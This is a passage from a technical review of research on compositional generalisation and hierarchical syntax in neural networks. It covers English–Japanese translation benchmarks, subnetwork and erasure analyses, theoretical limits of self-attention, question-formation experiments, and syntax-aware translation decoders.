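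Most of the generalisation patterns come from COGS and SLOG. The ten new patterns include adjectives in new positions and verbs in a new tense. In response to earlier objections to COGS, Kumon and colleagues gave 100 training examples, instead of one, of each word or structure that a test depends on. They also put some modified nouns at the front of training sentences and joined sentences so that no test sentence was longer than the longest training sentence.

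The researchers trained an LSTM and a Transformer from scratch on 43,800 sentence pairs and fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, on the same data.

| Model | Familiar kinds of sentence, exact match (%) | New combinations, exact match (%) | New combinations, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 93.4 | 9.6 | 64.9 |
| Transformer | 99.3 | 48.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama 2 | 99.4 | 80.6 | 95.5 |

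The Transformer mistranslated more than half of the new combinations, but its BLEU score was 84 because most words in the wrong translations were right.

The gap between lexical and structural generalisation was much smaller than on COGS. The Transformer scored 58.2% on lexical patterns and 45.2% on structural ones. It did worst, at 40.5%, on lexical patterns that also require a new word form, such as translating "offers" after seeing only "offered". But the structural average combines some very different results:

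| Pattern | Transformer (%) | Llama 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective in subject | 68.4 | 96.5 |
| Prepositional phrase in subject | 11.9 | 93.6 |
| Relative clause in subject | 1.2 | 75.9 |
| Relative clause in indirect object | 3.7 | 54.9 |
| Nested clauses, depth 3 | 79.8 | 97.4 |
| Nested clauses, depth 5–6 | 6.2 | 82.0 |
| Centre embedding, depth 5–6 | 11.7 | 75.9 |
| Stacked adjectives, depth 5–6 | 99.5 | 98.4 |

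The training data included depths one, two and four. The Transformer could usually handle the missing depth three but could rarely handle depths beyond four, except with adjectives, as in "the unique big square new red bag".

Kumon and colleagues think adjectives are easier because they come before the noun in both English and Japanese, whereas a prepositional phrase has to move from after the noun to before it. Unlike an adjective, a prepositional phrase can also put a second noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The baby in the room cried". This could also explain the SGET results, which do not distinguish between the two explanations. On SLOG, which involves no reordering into Japanese, accuracy was also lowest when a noun intervened.

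The kind of output also seems to matter. For relative clauses like "the guy that Ben gave a book to", the Transformer scored 43.2% on SGET, where the output is a Japanese translation, while a Transformer had scored only 4.7% on SLOG, where the output is a logical form. Kumon and colleagues suggest that this is because all the pieces of the correct translation occur somewhere in the training data, whereas the correct logical form contains something new. Their training set was also more helpful than SLOG's, so the kind of output may not explain the whole difference.

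### Longer training sentences and pretraining

To find out how much sentence length contributes to the failures on nesting, Kumon and colleagues trained the models again without the joined sentences.

| Model and pattern | Without joined sentences (%) | With joined sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, nested clauses, depth 3 | 53.1 | 79.8 |
| Transformer, nested clauses, depth 5–6 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
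| Transformer, centre embedding, depth 3 | 31.3 | 73.3 |
| Llama 2, nested clauses, depth 5–6 | 59.2 | 82.0 |

The joined sentences contain no deeper nesting, so the models must have benefited from the length itself. They also improved on deeply nested clauses in sentences shorter than the longest in training, where Llama 2's score rose from 63.1% to 84.3%. The Transformer reached only 6.7% on these sentences even with the added data, so unfamiliar length explains little of its difficulty with depth.

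Llama 2's high scores, like LLaMA's on SLOG, may overstate its ability to generalise, because its pretraining data may already have included the "unseen" structures. Kumon and colleagues point out that it would be difficult to find a structure that a large language model has definitely never seen. They also found that implausible wording made little difference, as Llama 2's score fell only from 80.6% to 79.1% when they stopped filtering out unlikely combinations of verbs and nouns.

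It may not matter in practice where Llama 2 learned these structures. With no built-in grammar, it translated most of these sentences correctly, but it got nearly half of the relative clauses in indirect objects wrong, even though the rest of each sentence used a small, familiar vocabulary.

### Looking for a better network inside the network

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) examines whether a small Transformer has learned more than its output suggests. Kumon and Yanaka trained some networks from scratch to translate English sentences into Japanese and others to convert them into logical forms. In the 80,000 training sentences, prepositional phrases modify only direct objects. In the test sentences, they modify indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a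 cup").

In each trained network, they searched for a subnetwork, a subset of the weights that performs better without the rest. Their method leaves the weights φ unchanged and learns a mask Z with a value between 0 and 1 for each one. Training the mask minimises

average loss of the network with weights φ × Z + λ × (expected number of weights kept)

The second term pushes the mask to drop every weight that does not help. After training, each mask value becomes 0 or 1.

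| Task | Network | Familiar sentences (%) | Phrase in indirect object (%) | Phrase in subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Whole | 99.9 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Translation | Subnetwork for indirect objects | 99.8 | 91.4 | – |
| Translation | Subnetwork for subjects | 96.5 | – | 57.0 |
| Logical forms | Whole | 99.8 | 55.3 | 0.1 |
| Logical forms | Subnetwork for indirect objects | 94.3 | 91.2 | – |
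| Logical forms | Subnetwork for subjects | 98.3 | – | 12.4 |

The whole network scored 0.0% on subjects, lower than the Transformer's 11.9% on SGET. One likely reason is that Kumon and Yanaka left out the training sentences with a modified noun at the front.

The subnetworks' scores do not measure generalisation in the usual sense, because the researchers trained each mask on one part of the generalisation set, with many examples of the new structure, and tested it on the other. Kumon and Yanaka cite earlier evidence that such masks learn little of a task themselves. The low score for subjects in logical forms supports this, since a mask that could learn the task alone should have scored higher than 12.4%. The trained network therefore probably contains most of what it needs for indirect objects, but nothing in the ordinary training data favours using those parts alone.

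### Erasing syntactic information

A subnetwork can score highly without using syntax. To test whether it does use syntax, Kumon and Yanaka applied LEACE, which changes the vectors inside a network so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen property from them, to every layer in turn. If accuracy falls after a property is removed, the network was probably relying on it.

Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero. Kumon and Yanaka then erased only the information about prepositional phrases that modify indirect objects. A subnetwork that used a general rule for these phrases should have failed completely on them. Accuracy fell, but by much less than before, so they concluded that the subnetwork for indirect objects relies partly on an unidentified shortcut that does not follow the sentence's structure.

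Erasing the corresponding information for subjects lowered accuracy almost as much as erasing all phrase boundaries. The subnetwork therefore seems to have used the structure of these sentences when it translated them correctly. Erasing the information about modified direct objects raised its accuracy, especially for logical forms. The network had apparently associated the construction too strongly with the position in which it had learned it.

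LEACE removes only information that a linear classifier could read, so some syntax could remain in another form. Kumon and Yanaka argue that little does, because erasing all the syntax left almost no accuracy. This argument is weaker for the narrower properties, some of which could survive the erasure. The erasure left word meanings mostly intact. A classifier that translated single words from the network's vectors lost only a few points of accuracy in most cases.

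The researchers also repeated the analysis at different stages of training. In translation, accuracy with syntactic information erased hardly changed after the first 200 of 500 passes through the data, while the intact subnetwork kept improving. This suggests that the network learned the shortcut early and learned to use syntax more slowly.

### More kinds of phrase in the training data

Kumon and Yanaka also added training sentences in which relative clauses modify both direct and indirect objects. The training data still contained no prepositional phrases in indirect objects, but the whole network's accuracy on sentences with this structure improved by about 40%. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers erased the relevant syntactic information, so the network seems to have learned a more general rule from the extra sentences.

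Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, offer a broader explanation of this kind. They count how many different rules build each type of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" come from the same rule, while "a cat on a mat" comes from another. In COGS, hundreds of nouns appear as both subjects and objects, which is plenty of evidence that a new noun can do so too, but very few kinds of noun phrase appear in both positions, so a model has little evidence that a new kind can.

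Moisio and colleagues made versions of COGS and SLOG with adjectives, plurals and more tenses. They also made over a hundred versions of SCAN, an older benchmark of artificial commands. They found that accuracy rose with the number of rules, and this relationship was equally strong for lexical and structural generalisation. They concluded that the earlier gap between the two came mainly from the datasets rather than the Transformer.

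This is also a reply to researchers who consider the structural tests unfair. In 2019, Geiger and colleagues proposed that a fair training set should show every operation applied to every form of input that the operation takes in the test. By that standard, all three structural tests in COGS are unfair. Moisio and colleagues object that the standard is too strict, because it rules out the generalisation the tests are meant to measure. Their results support this objection, since a Transformer can learn to apply an operation to a new form of phrase if it has seen enough other forms.

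### Translating with the grammar in the prompt

A model that can follow instructions can be given the grammar instead of having to infer it. Petty and colleagues put a complete synchronous grammar in the prompt, along with one sentence to translate. They made up all the words, so the model could not have seen either language before. They also invited the model to work through the sentence step by step before answering.

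In the main experiment, the source language had English word order and the target language put the verb last. These are the percentages of exact matches for three OpenAI models from 2025:

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 4.6 |
| 837 | 91.2 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| 4,037 | 75.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| 8,037 | 48.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Most of the rules in a large grammar are dictionary entries. Sentence length mattered less than grammar size. Averaged over grammar sizes, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 95.0% on sentences of about five words to 73.4% on those of about 36 words.

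Changing the word order of the target language made little difference to GPT-5. With 4,026 rules, it scored 47.1% when both languages had the same order, 52.9% when the target language put the verb last, and 45.8% when it put the object first and the subject last. In the main experiment, GPT-5 scored 75.0% under almost the same conditions that gave 52.9% here, so small differences between these scores mean little. Its most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, leaving a source word untranslated and omitting a word. It also invented words, mainly when the target language used a different script. It never produced a correct translation into Hebrew script with vowel marks. GPT-5's main difficulty therefore seems to be looking up and copying many unfamiliar words rather than rearranging them.

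Three results qualify this conclusion. First, the weaker models did have trouble with word order. With 46 rules, GPT-5-nano scored 89.2% when the languages had the same word order and 12.1% when the verb had to move to the end, although it still produced all the right words 80.4% of the time. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, fell from 37.1% to zero.

GPT-5 also made some word-order errors in the main experiment. With 837 rules, about half of its wrong translations contained exactly the right words in the wrong order. With 8,037 rules, the proportion fell to about one in seven because errors in the words themselves had become much more common.

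The third qualification concerns agreement. When verbs in either language changed with the person and number of the subject, GPT-5 scored only 40 to 45% even with 25 rules, compared with 99.6% when neither language marked agreement. Part of this drop may come from the way the items were built or scored rather than from a syntactic weakness. GPT-5 did just as badly when only the source language had agreement, even though it could then ignore the endings. GPT-5-mini's scores in that condition also matched GPT-5's to three decimal places on the four smallest grammar sizes, and two models of such different ability would not normally fail equally often.

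The grammars had little ambiguity and no prepositional phrases, the construction that caused the most trouble on COGS. No results seem to be available yet for models released after GPT-5.

### What fixed-depth Transformers can compute

Some researchers have asked whether the Transformer's design causes its failures on nested structure. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, regardless of input length. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied what this implies for strings made of two kinds of bracket, such as "([])", where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Centre embedding poses a similar problem, because the verbs must match their subjects in reverse order.

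Hahn first considered hard attention, in which each attention head looks only at the position with the highest score. For any such network, one can set a small share of the input symbols so that they draw the attention of the first layer's heads, then do the same for each later layer. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with input length. Suppose the string also begins with a long run of opening brackets and ends with a long run of closing ones. The symbols in between can still make it balanced or unbalanced, but the output depends on almost none of them, so the network must get some strings wrong.

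Real Transformers use soft attention, which averages over all positions. Hahn proved that, as a result, changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. If two long enough strings differ only in one distant symbol, the network cannot confidently predict a round bracket after one and a square bracket after the other.

This second result limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed this with another problem from Hahn's paper, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They set the weights of a two-layer Transformer by hand so that it answers correctly at any length, though its margin shrinks as the string gets longer. They also showed that layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's vectors, can restore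 the margin, because in its original form it breaks an assumption in Hahn's proof. As with Bruns's hand-written program for COGS, a Transformer could represent the solution, but Transformers did not learn it in training.

Chiang and Cholak also found a practical problem with attention in long inputs. If one position has an attention score c higher than all the others, its share of the attention is

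eᶜ / (eᶜ + n − 1)

With c = 5, the share is 94% for n = 10 but only 13% for n = 1,000. Multiplying the scores by log n keeps it above 99% in both cases. This change also helped translation systems generalise to longer sentences.

Hahn's results are about unlimited nesting, which people do not produce. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) proved that a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers can recognise bracket strings nested up to depth D, and that a soft-attention network with two layers can generate them. In the paper's experiments, trained networks also handled longer strings almost perfectly.

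The theory therefore does not explain the low scores on SGET. A small Transformer should be able to handle nesting five or six levels deep, at least in the simplified form of brackets. A prepositional phrase in the subject is no more deeply nested than one in the object, yet it causes some of the worst failures. The patterns in a network's training data are a more likely cause than a limit on what it can compute.

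### Extra layers, extra space and reasoning steps

General context-free languages are harder to recognise than bracket languages. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no Transformer of fixed depth can recognise every context-free language. In *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) worked out how much extra computation would be enough to do so. They allowed the network to repeat some layers a number of times that depends on the input length, and to add blank padding symbols as working space.

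The method resembles chart parsing but does not build phrases strictly from short to long. It can also analyse a phrase with a gap in it and fill the gap separately. If the gaps are chosen to split the tree into pieces of similar size, the number of rounds grows only with log N. However, the method needs about N⁶ padding symbols. A phrase with a gap has four boundaries, so there are about N⁴ such phrases, and each can split in about N² ways.

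| Kind of grammar | Padding symbols | Repetitions of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | N⁶ | log N |
| Unambiguous | N³ | (log N)² |
| Unambiguous, with at most one phrase symbol on the right of each rule | N² | log N |

These are growth rates, not exact counts, but for 20 words N⁶ is 64 million and N³ is 8,000. Ambiguity therefore greatly increases the computation needed, and English is often ambiguous. In experiments, repeating layers and adding padding improved accuracy on the harder languages by 4 to 8 points.

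These limits also matter less for short inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a Transformer can recognise any regular language, a simpler class than the context-free ones, if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A network of fixed depth can therefore do so up to a maximum length that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Ordinary sentences may well be short enough for a deep network.

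Padding alone does not overcome the limit. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that a fixed-depth network stays within the same class of constant-depth circuits even with a large amount of padding. Padding gives the network more room to compute, but only repeated layers let it carry out more steps in sequence.

When a decoder writes out reasoning steps, each token becomes part of its input, so later computations can build on earlier results. Hahn notes that his limits do not cover this case, and contrasts them with a 2019 proof by Pérez and colleagues that a Transformer can carry out any computation if it may write as many tokens as it needs. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) provides some experimental support, reporting that small Transformers were much more successful at combining familiar operations in new ways when they could process their own intermediate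 results.

A decoder that translates directly can read back only the translation so far of its own output. A model that reasons first can write down a parse and then follow it. Petty and colleagues suggested this in their prompt, so GPT-5's scores may overstate how well it would apply the same grammar without intermediate steps.

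## Turning statements into questions with sequence decoders and tree decoders

T5 may have failed Yao and Koller's agreement questions because it had learned an unintended rule that fitted all its training data. English yes-no questions are a good test of which rule a network has learned, because two simple rules for forming them give the same result for most sentences but differ on one easily recognised kind.

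### Two rules that fit the same examples

The statement "The newts do see my yak who does fly" becomes "Do the newts see my yak who does fly?" Two rules produce this question. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do" or "will") of the main clause to the front. The linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They give different results when a relative clause modifies the subject:

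- Statement: Your zebras that **don't** dance **do** chuckle.
- Hierarchical rule: **Do** your zebras that don't dance chuckle?
- Linear rule: **Don't** your zebras that dance do chuckle?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions of this kind but all learn the hierarchical rule, so they must have an innate bias toward rules based on structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

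In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained neural networks on data with the same gap. Each of their 100,000 training examples ends with a marker that indicates whether the network should copy the statement or turn it into a question.

| Statement | Copied in training | Turned into a question in training |
|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | Yes | Yes |
| Relative clause on the object | Yes | Yes |
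| Relative clause on the subject | Yes | No |

The networks were tested on the missing combination. Most garbled the question after its first word, so McCoy and colleagues scored only that word, which is "do" under the hierarchical rule and "don't" under the linear one. Most networks began with one of these two auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a score of 5% means a network followed the linear rule in about 95% of cases.

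### Recurrent networks

The first experiments used encoder-decoder networks with three kinds of recurrent unit, the part that updates the network's memory after each word. Some of the networks also had attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's vectors for all the words instead of only the last one. Location-based attention selects positions without considering what is there, and content-based attention takes the vectors at those positions into account. The table shows how often each network followed the hierarchical rule, as the median of 100 training runs:

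| Recurrent unit | No attention (%) | Location-based (%) | Content-based (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | (failed the ordinary test) | 43 | 64 |
| GRU (gated recurrent unit) | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Two combinations favoured the hierarchical rule, though nothing in their design is obviously connected to syntax. Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs seems to come from the GRU's memory values, which always stay between −1 and 1. This limit may make it harder for the network to count positions. When McCoy and colleagues imposed a similar limit on the LSTM with location-based attention, its score rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the corresponding GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

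Scores also depended heavily on chance. Runs of the simple recurrent network with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90%, although they differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

### Trees in the encoder, the decoder or both

McCoy and colleagues then tried networks designed around trees. One, a modified LSTM whose memory is supposed to develop a tree-like organisation by itself, scored 5%.

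The others received the correct constituency trees. A tree encoder combines the vectors of two neighbouring parts into one vector for the phrase they form, and repeats this until it has a single vector for the sentence. A tree decoder does the reverse, splitting the sentence's vector into two, one for each branch, and continuing until it reaches single words. All four networks below use GRUs without attention.

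| Encoder | Decoder | Ordinary test, whole sentence correct (%) | New questions, hierarchical rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Sequential | 88 | 3 |
| Sequential | Tree | 0 | 90 |
| Tree | Sequential | 96 | 13 |
| Tree | Tree | 96 | 99 |

The last two rows are the best evidence about the decoder. Both networks had a tree encoder and passed the ordinary test, but changing the decoder from sequential to tree raised the score from 13% to 99%. The network with a tree encoder and a tree decoder wrote 69% of the new questions without any error, while all the others managed close to 0%.

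The table does not show that a tree decoder is enough by itself. With a sequential encoder, the tree decoder usually began with the right auxiliary, but in the median run it wrote none of the ordinary test sentences correctly. This was mostly because it confused words of the same part of speech, such as "my" and "your". Its 90% is therefore hard to interpret.

The tree decoder also had an advantage over an ordinary decoder, because it received the correct tree of the question it was about to write. That tree has two positions for "don't dance" and one for "chuckle", while the linear rule would need one for "dance" and two for "do chuckle", so the tree gives a clue to the correct rule. This clue may have helped the decoder write the words after the first, and perhaps the first word too, but a second task makes it unlikely that the clue explains the whole result.

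### The tense task and incorrect trees

In tense reinflection, the network changes a sentence from the past to the present tense. English past-tense verbs like "swam" have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network has to work out the number of the present-tense verb:

- Past: My zebra by the yaks swam.
- Hierarchical rule (agree with the subject): My zebra by the yaks **swims**.
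- Linear rule (agree with the most recent noun): My zebra by the yaks **swim**.

Both answers have the same tree, so the tree's shape cannot show which is right. The network with two trees still followed the hierarchical rule 94% of the time. No sequential network scored above 4%, and the two that had favoured the hierarchical rule for questions scored zero. The earlier success of those two therefore probably came from some feature of the question task rather than a general preference for structure.

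McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the trees had to be correct. They gave the tree network right-branching trees, which group "my yak does giggle" as [my [yak [does giggle]]], splitting up the subject. They also gave a sequential network the correct trees as brackets in its input and output text.

| Network | Structure supplied | Questions (%) | Tense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | None | 1 | 4 |
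| Sequential | Correct trees, as brackets in the text | 35 | 0 |
| Tree | Right-branching trees | 5 | 7 |
| Tree | Correct trees | 99 | 94 |

The paper gives both 1% and 3% for the sequential network on questions. Neither tree-shaped computation nor information about the correct tree was enough alone. The poor result with brackets agrees with what Yao and Koller found when they gave BART bracketed trees on COGS.

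The tree network could still learn the linear rule. When the training questions included subjects with relative clauses and always followed that rule, it got the first word right every time. Its trees therefore biased it when the data were ambiguous, but clear evidence could override that bias.

### Transformers and pretraining

Transformers looked even worse than recurrent networks at first. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained small encoder-decoder Transformers on the same kind of data. In the median run, only 0.03% of the new questions began with the main auxiliary. The networks also followed linear rules for tense and for placing "not". In a sentence like "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", they mostly negated the first verb instead of the main one.

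Pretrained models did much better. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5 and BART on a similar training set. T5 chose the main auxiliary 87% of the time and BART 96%, compared with 7% for a small Transformer trained from scratch. The multilingual model mT5 scored 99% in English and 100% in German. Networks of the same design with randomised weights never scored above 50% on English questions, so size alone does not explain the improvement.

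The same model families failed on modified subjects in COGS, but here they copied such subjects during fine-tuning and wrote ordinary English or German.

mT5 could have learned the correct rule directly from examples in its pretraining text. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million sentences of that text for statements next to the corresponding question. They found 13 pairs with two auxiliaries, all consistent with both rules. They then multiplied the frequency of such pairs by the frequency of relative clauses on subjects, and estimated that mT5 had seen about two pairs consistent with only one of the rules.

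This estimate probably understates the evidence. A question such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" supports the hierarchical rule even without the matching statement, and web text must contain many such questions. Pretraining clearly produced the preference, but may have done so partly through direct examples.

### Longer training and the training objective

The next experiments produced hierarchical behaviour without any pretraining. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept training decoder-only Transformers long after they had mastered the familiar kinds of question. At the point where earlier studies would have stopped training, average accuracy on the new kinds was below 40%. With more training it rose to at least 80%, and some runs were nearly perfect. Networks of intermediate depth did best.

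Murty and colleagues blamed the earlier failures on stopping training too soon. But Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that Murty and colleagues had also changed the training objective. The earlier networks learned only to produce the output, while a language model also learns to predict the input. If a statement takes up tokens 1 to 11 and its question takes up tokens 12 to 21, the loss covers only tokens 12 to 21 for the earlier networks and all 21 for a language model.

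Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, all with long training. Only language modelling gave high scores on every task, which shows that long training alone is not enough. On English questions, language modelling averaged about 75%, with some runs at 100%. No other objective averaged more than 60%, even when they varied the network's size. A GRU also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when they trained it as a language model, but not when they trained it only on the output.

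The successful networks still contained the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of a network's attention heads to isolate one part that always followed the hierarchical rule and another that always followed the linear rule. Both parts remained through most of training. When the training data included 10,000 examples that ruled out the linear rule, they could not find a part that followed it.

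They suggest that language models prefer the hierarchical rule because it gives a simpler account of whole sentences. To test this, they wrote grammars for a simplified agreement task and compared them by Bayes' rule:

log p(grammar | data) = log p(grammar) + log p(data | grammar) + constant

The first term is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, and the second is higher for grammars that fit the data better.

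| Training data | Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 sentence patterns | Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 |
| 120 sentence patterns | Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| 12 sentence patterns | Hierarchical | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| 12 sentence patterns | Linear | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| 12 sentence patterns | Any word type can follow any other | −51 | −121 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the linear grammar fits slightly better but needs many more rules, so the hierarchical grammar scores highest overall. A Transformer trained on these data followed the hierarchical rule almost every time. With only 12 patterns, a grammar with almost no structure scores highest, and the Transformer showed no preference between the two rules. The match between the grammar scores and the Transformer's behaviour is encouraging, but it rests on two datasets for one artificial task.

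### Evidence from other sentences

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that whether a model learns the hierarchical rule for questions depends heavily on the copied statements, which earlier studies had included mainly to make the networks familiar with every kind of sentence. They trained each version of a small language model 50 times. When no copied statement had a relative clause on its subject, all 50 runs failed to learn the rule. When every copied statement had one, most runs learned it, although the training questions were the same and still fitted both rules.

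In such statements, the relative clause separates the subject from its verb, so recent words are a poor guide to whether "do" or "does" comes next. This may also explain why the training objective matters. A network trained only on the output can copy a statement word by word from the input, whereas a language model must also predict the statement when it first appears. However, one output-only objective matched language modelling on German questions and on passives in some settings, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

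The variety of tree shapes among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five shapes, the networks memorised them. With 5 to 20, accuracy on the new questions swung up and down during training. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the copied statements had no relative clause on the subject, variety among the remaining 1% led the networks to settle on the linear rule.

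In one of their 2020 experiments, McCoy and colleagues trained a sequential GRU on the question and tense tasks together, with auxiliaries in both. Its score on the ambiguous tense task rose from 4% to 99%. They think it learned from copied statements in the question data, such as "My zebras by the yak do read", where the verb agrees with the subject and not the nearest noun.

### Text on the scale of a child's experience

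All these training sets are artificial. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on more realistic text, mostly transcribed speech, and used about as much as a child hears. Its benchmark, PoSH-Bench, uses minimal pairs, such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and a version that fronts the wrong auxiliary, so guessing scores 50%.

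| Training text | Transformer (%) | 5-gram model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Child-scale, 10 million words, disambiguating questions removed | 55.7 | 60.7 |
| Child-scale, 50 million words, disambiguating questions removed | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| Child-scale, 50 million words, with those questions | 54.1 | 50.1 |
| Wikipedia, 50 million words | 58.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-2's training text (40 GB) | 78.7 | – |

Yang and colleagues take above-chance scores as evidence that Transformers learn structure from indirect evidence. For questions, these scores are weak support because a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the previous four, did better than the Transformer on the text without disambiguating questions. Yang and colleagues also conclude that child-scale text works better than Wikipedia for questions, but the Transformer's raw scores show the opposite.

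Yang and colleagues then built biases into a small Transformer trained on 10 million words. One version first learned to predict nested brackets, one favoured recent words less and less as training went on, and one learned to make its attention follow dependency trees. These biases improved scores on general grammar tests but had smaller and less consistent effects on PoSH-Bench. The tree-based version did improve on questions, so the researchers' conclusion that the benefits do not carry over is too broad for this construction.

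### Missing bias or missing data

McCoy and colleagues suggested that human-like generalisation may need syntactic structure in the network's design. Later results rule out the strong form of this claim, because Transformers and even GRUs without trees learned the hierarchical rule from training data that contained none of the disputed questions.

Missing data can't be the whole explanation either. Networks with different objectives learned different rules from the same examples, and so did networks that differed only in their random seed. The tree network followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks with an objective that usually failed for sequential networks. A structural bias therefore seems to make a network less dependent on having the right examples. But someone has to supply correct trees, including one for the sentence that the decoder has not yet generated.

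Trees can do little to improve the largest models' performance on this construction. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two questions was grammatical, it answered correctly 97 to 100% of the time. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, reports a perfect score for GPT-4 on English questions, but that test seems too easy. Its example of an ungrammatical question is "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?", and the corresponding statement does not contain "had". The linear rule would give "Is the boy who crying will go outside?", so a model could reject the example without knowing which auxiliary to move.

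A model that handles questions well may still fail on rarer constructions. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) tested eight models on sentences in which one question word accounts for two gaps, and all except LLaMA preferred the ungrammatical version in most cases.

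## Translation decoders that produce the target sentence's syntax

McCoy and colleagues gave their tree decoder the correct tree for its output. This is impossible in translation because the target sentence does not exist yet, so the decoder has to learn the structure along with the words. Researchers tried several ways to do this in 2017 and 2018. All of them used an automatic parser to supply the structure for the target side of the training data, but the finished systems translated without one. Translating "Jane hatte eine Katze." as "Jane had a cat." shows how the designs differ.

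### Four designs

Aharoni and Goldberg (2017), in *Towards String-to-Tree Neural Machine Translation*, kept an ordinary recurrent encoder-decoder and changed only its training data. The decoder writes the tree as text:

```
(ROOT (S (NP Jane )NP (VP had (NP a cat )NP )VP . )S )ROOT
```

Each labelled bracket is a token, so the decoder takes 15 steps instead of 5, and a program deletes the brackets afterwards. When the decoder chooses "had", it can use the fact that it has already closed the subject and opened a verb phrase. Nothing forces the brackets to match, but 5,970 of 6,003 outputs on the development data were valid trees.

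Nădejde, Reddy and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Target Language CCG Supertags Improves Neural Machine Translation*, used a more compact code. Before each word, the decoder writes the word's type in combinatory categorial grammar, the formalism that Wei later applied to SLOG. Slightly simplified, the output is:

```
NP Jane   (S\NP)/NP had   NP/N a   N cat   . .
```

The type of "had" means that it forms a sentence once it has a noun phrase on its right and another on its left. Types can also let the decoder rely on a recent type instead of remembering the first word of a question. In "What city is the Taj Mahal in?", the type of "is" indicates that a preposition must follow. In "Where is the Taj Mahal?", "is" has a different type, and no preposition should follow.

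Eriguchi, Tsuruoka and Cho (2017), in *Learning to Parse and Translate Improves Neural Machine Translation*, joined the decoder to a recurrent neural network grammar. During training, the combined network predicts a series of actions as well as the words. Without the full stop, the series is:

1. Shift "Jane", then shift "had".
2. Reduce: attach "Jane" to "had" as its subject.
3. Shift "a", then shift "cat".
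4. Reduce: attach "a" to "cat".
5. Reduce: attach "cat" to "had" as its object.

At each reduce step, the network computes one vector for the new phrase from the vectors of its parts. Training maximises log p(words, actions | source sentence), so the encoder and decoder have to help predict both the words and the actions. After training, Eriguchi and colleagues removed the grammar and used the decoder alone to translate, so the final system produces no tree and needs no extra time.

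The last design expands a tree from the top. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2018), in *A Tree-based Decoder for Neural Machine Translation*, used one recurrent network to choose grammar rules and another to write words:

| Rule chosen | Words written |
|---|---|
| ROOT → S | |
| S → NP VP PUNC | |
| NP → words | Jane |
| VP → words NP | had |
| NP → words | a cat |
| PUNC → words | . |

Gū, Shavarani and Sarkar (2018), in *Top-down Tree Structured Decoding with Syntactic Connections for Neural Machine Translation*, expanded the tree one level at a time instead. For "Jane had a cat.", their decoder produces S, then "NP VP .", then "Jane", "had" and NP, and finally "a cat". It computes each item from its parent and its left neighbour. Since "had" has no left neighbour within its phrase, an extra connection links it to the noun phrase before its parent, VP.

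These are the scores of single systems translating into English:

| Study | Source language | Sentence pairs | Plain decoder (BLEU) | With target syntax (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and Goldberg | German | 4.5 million | 31.19 | 32.13 |
| Aharoni and Goldberg | German | about 170,000 | 14.16 | 16.13 |
| Nădejde and colleagues | German | 4.5 million | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| Nădejde and colleagues | Romanian | 606,000 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
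| Eriguchi and colleagues | German | 166,000 | 16.61 | 16.41 |
| Eriguchi and colleagues | Russian | 131,000 | 12.03 | 12.46 |
| Eriguchi and colleagues | Czech | 134,000 | 11.22 | 12.06 |
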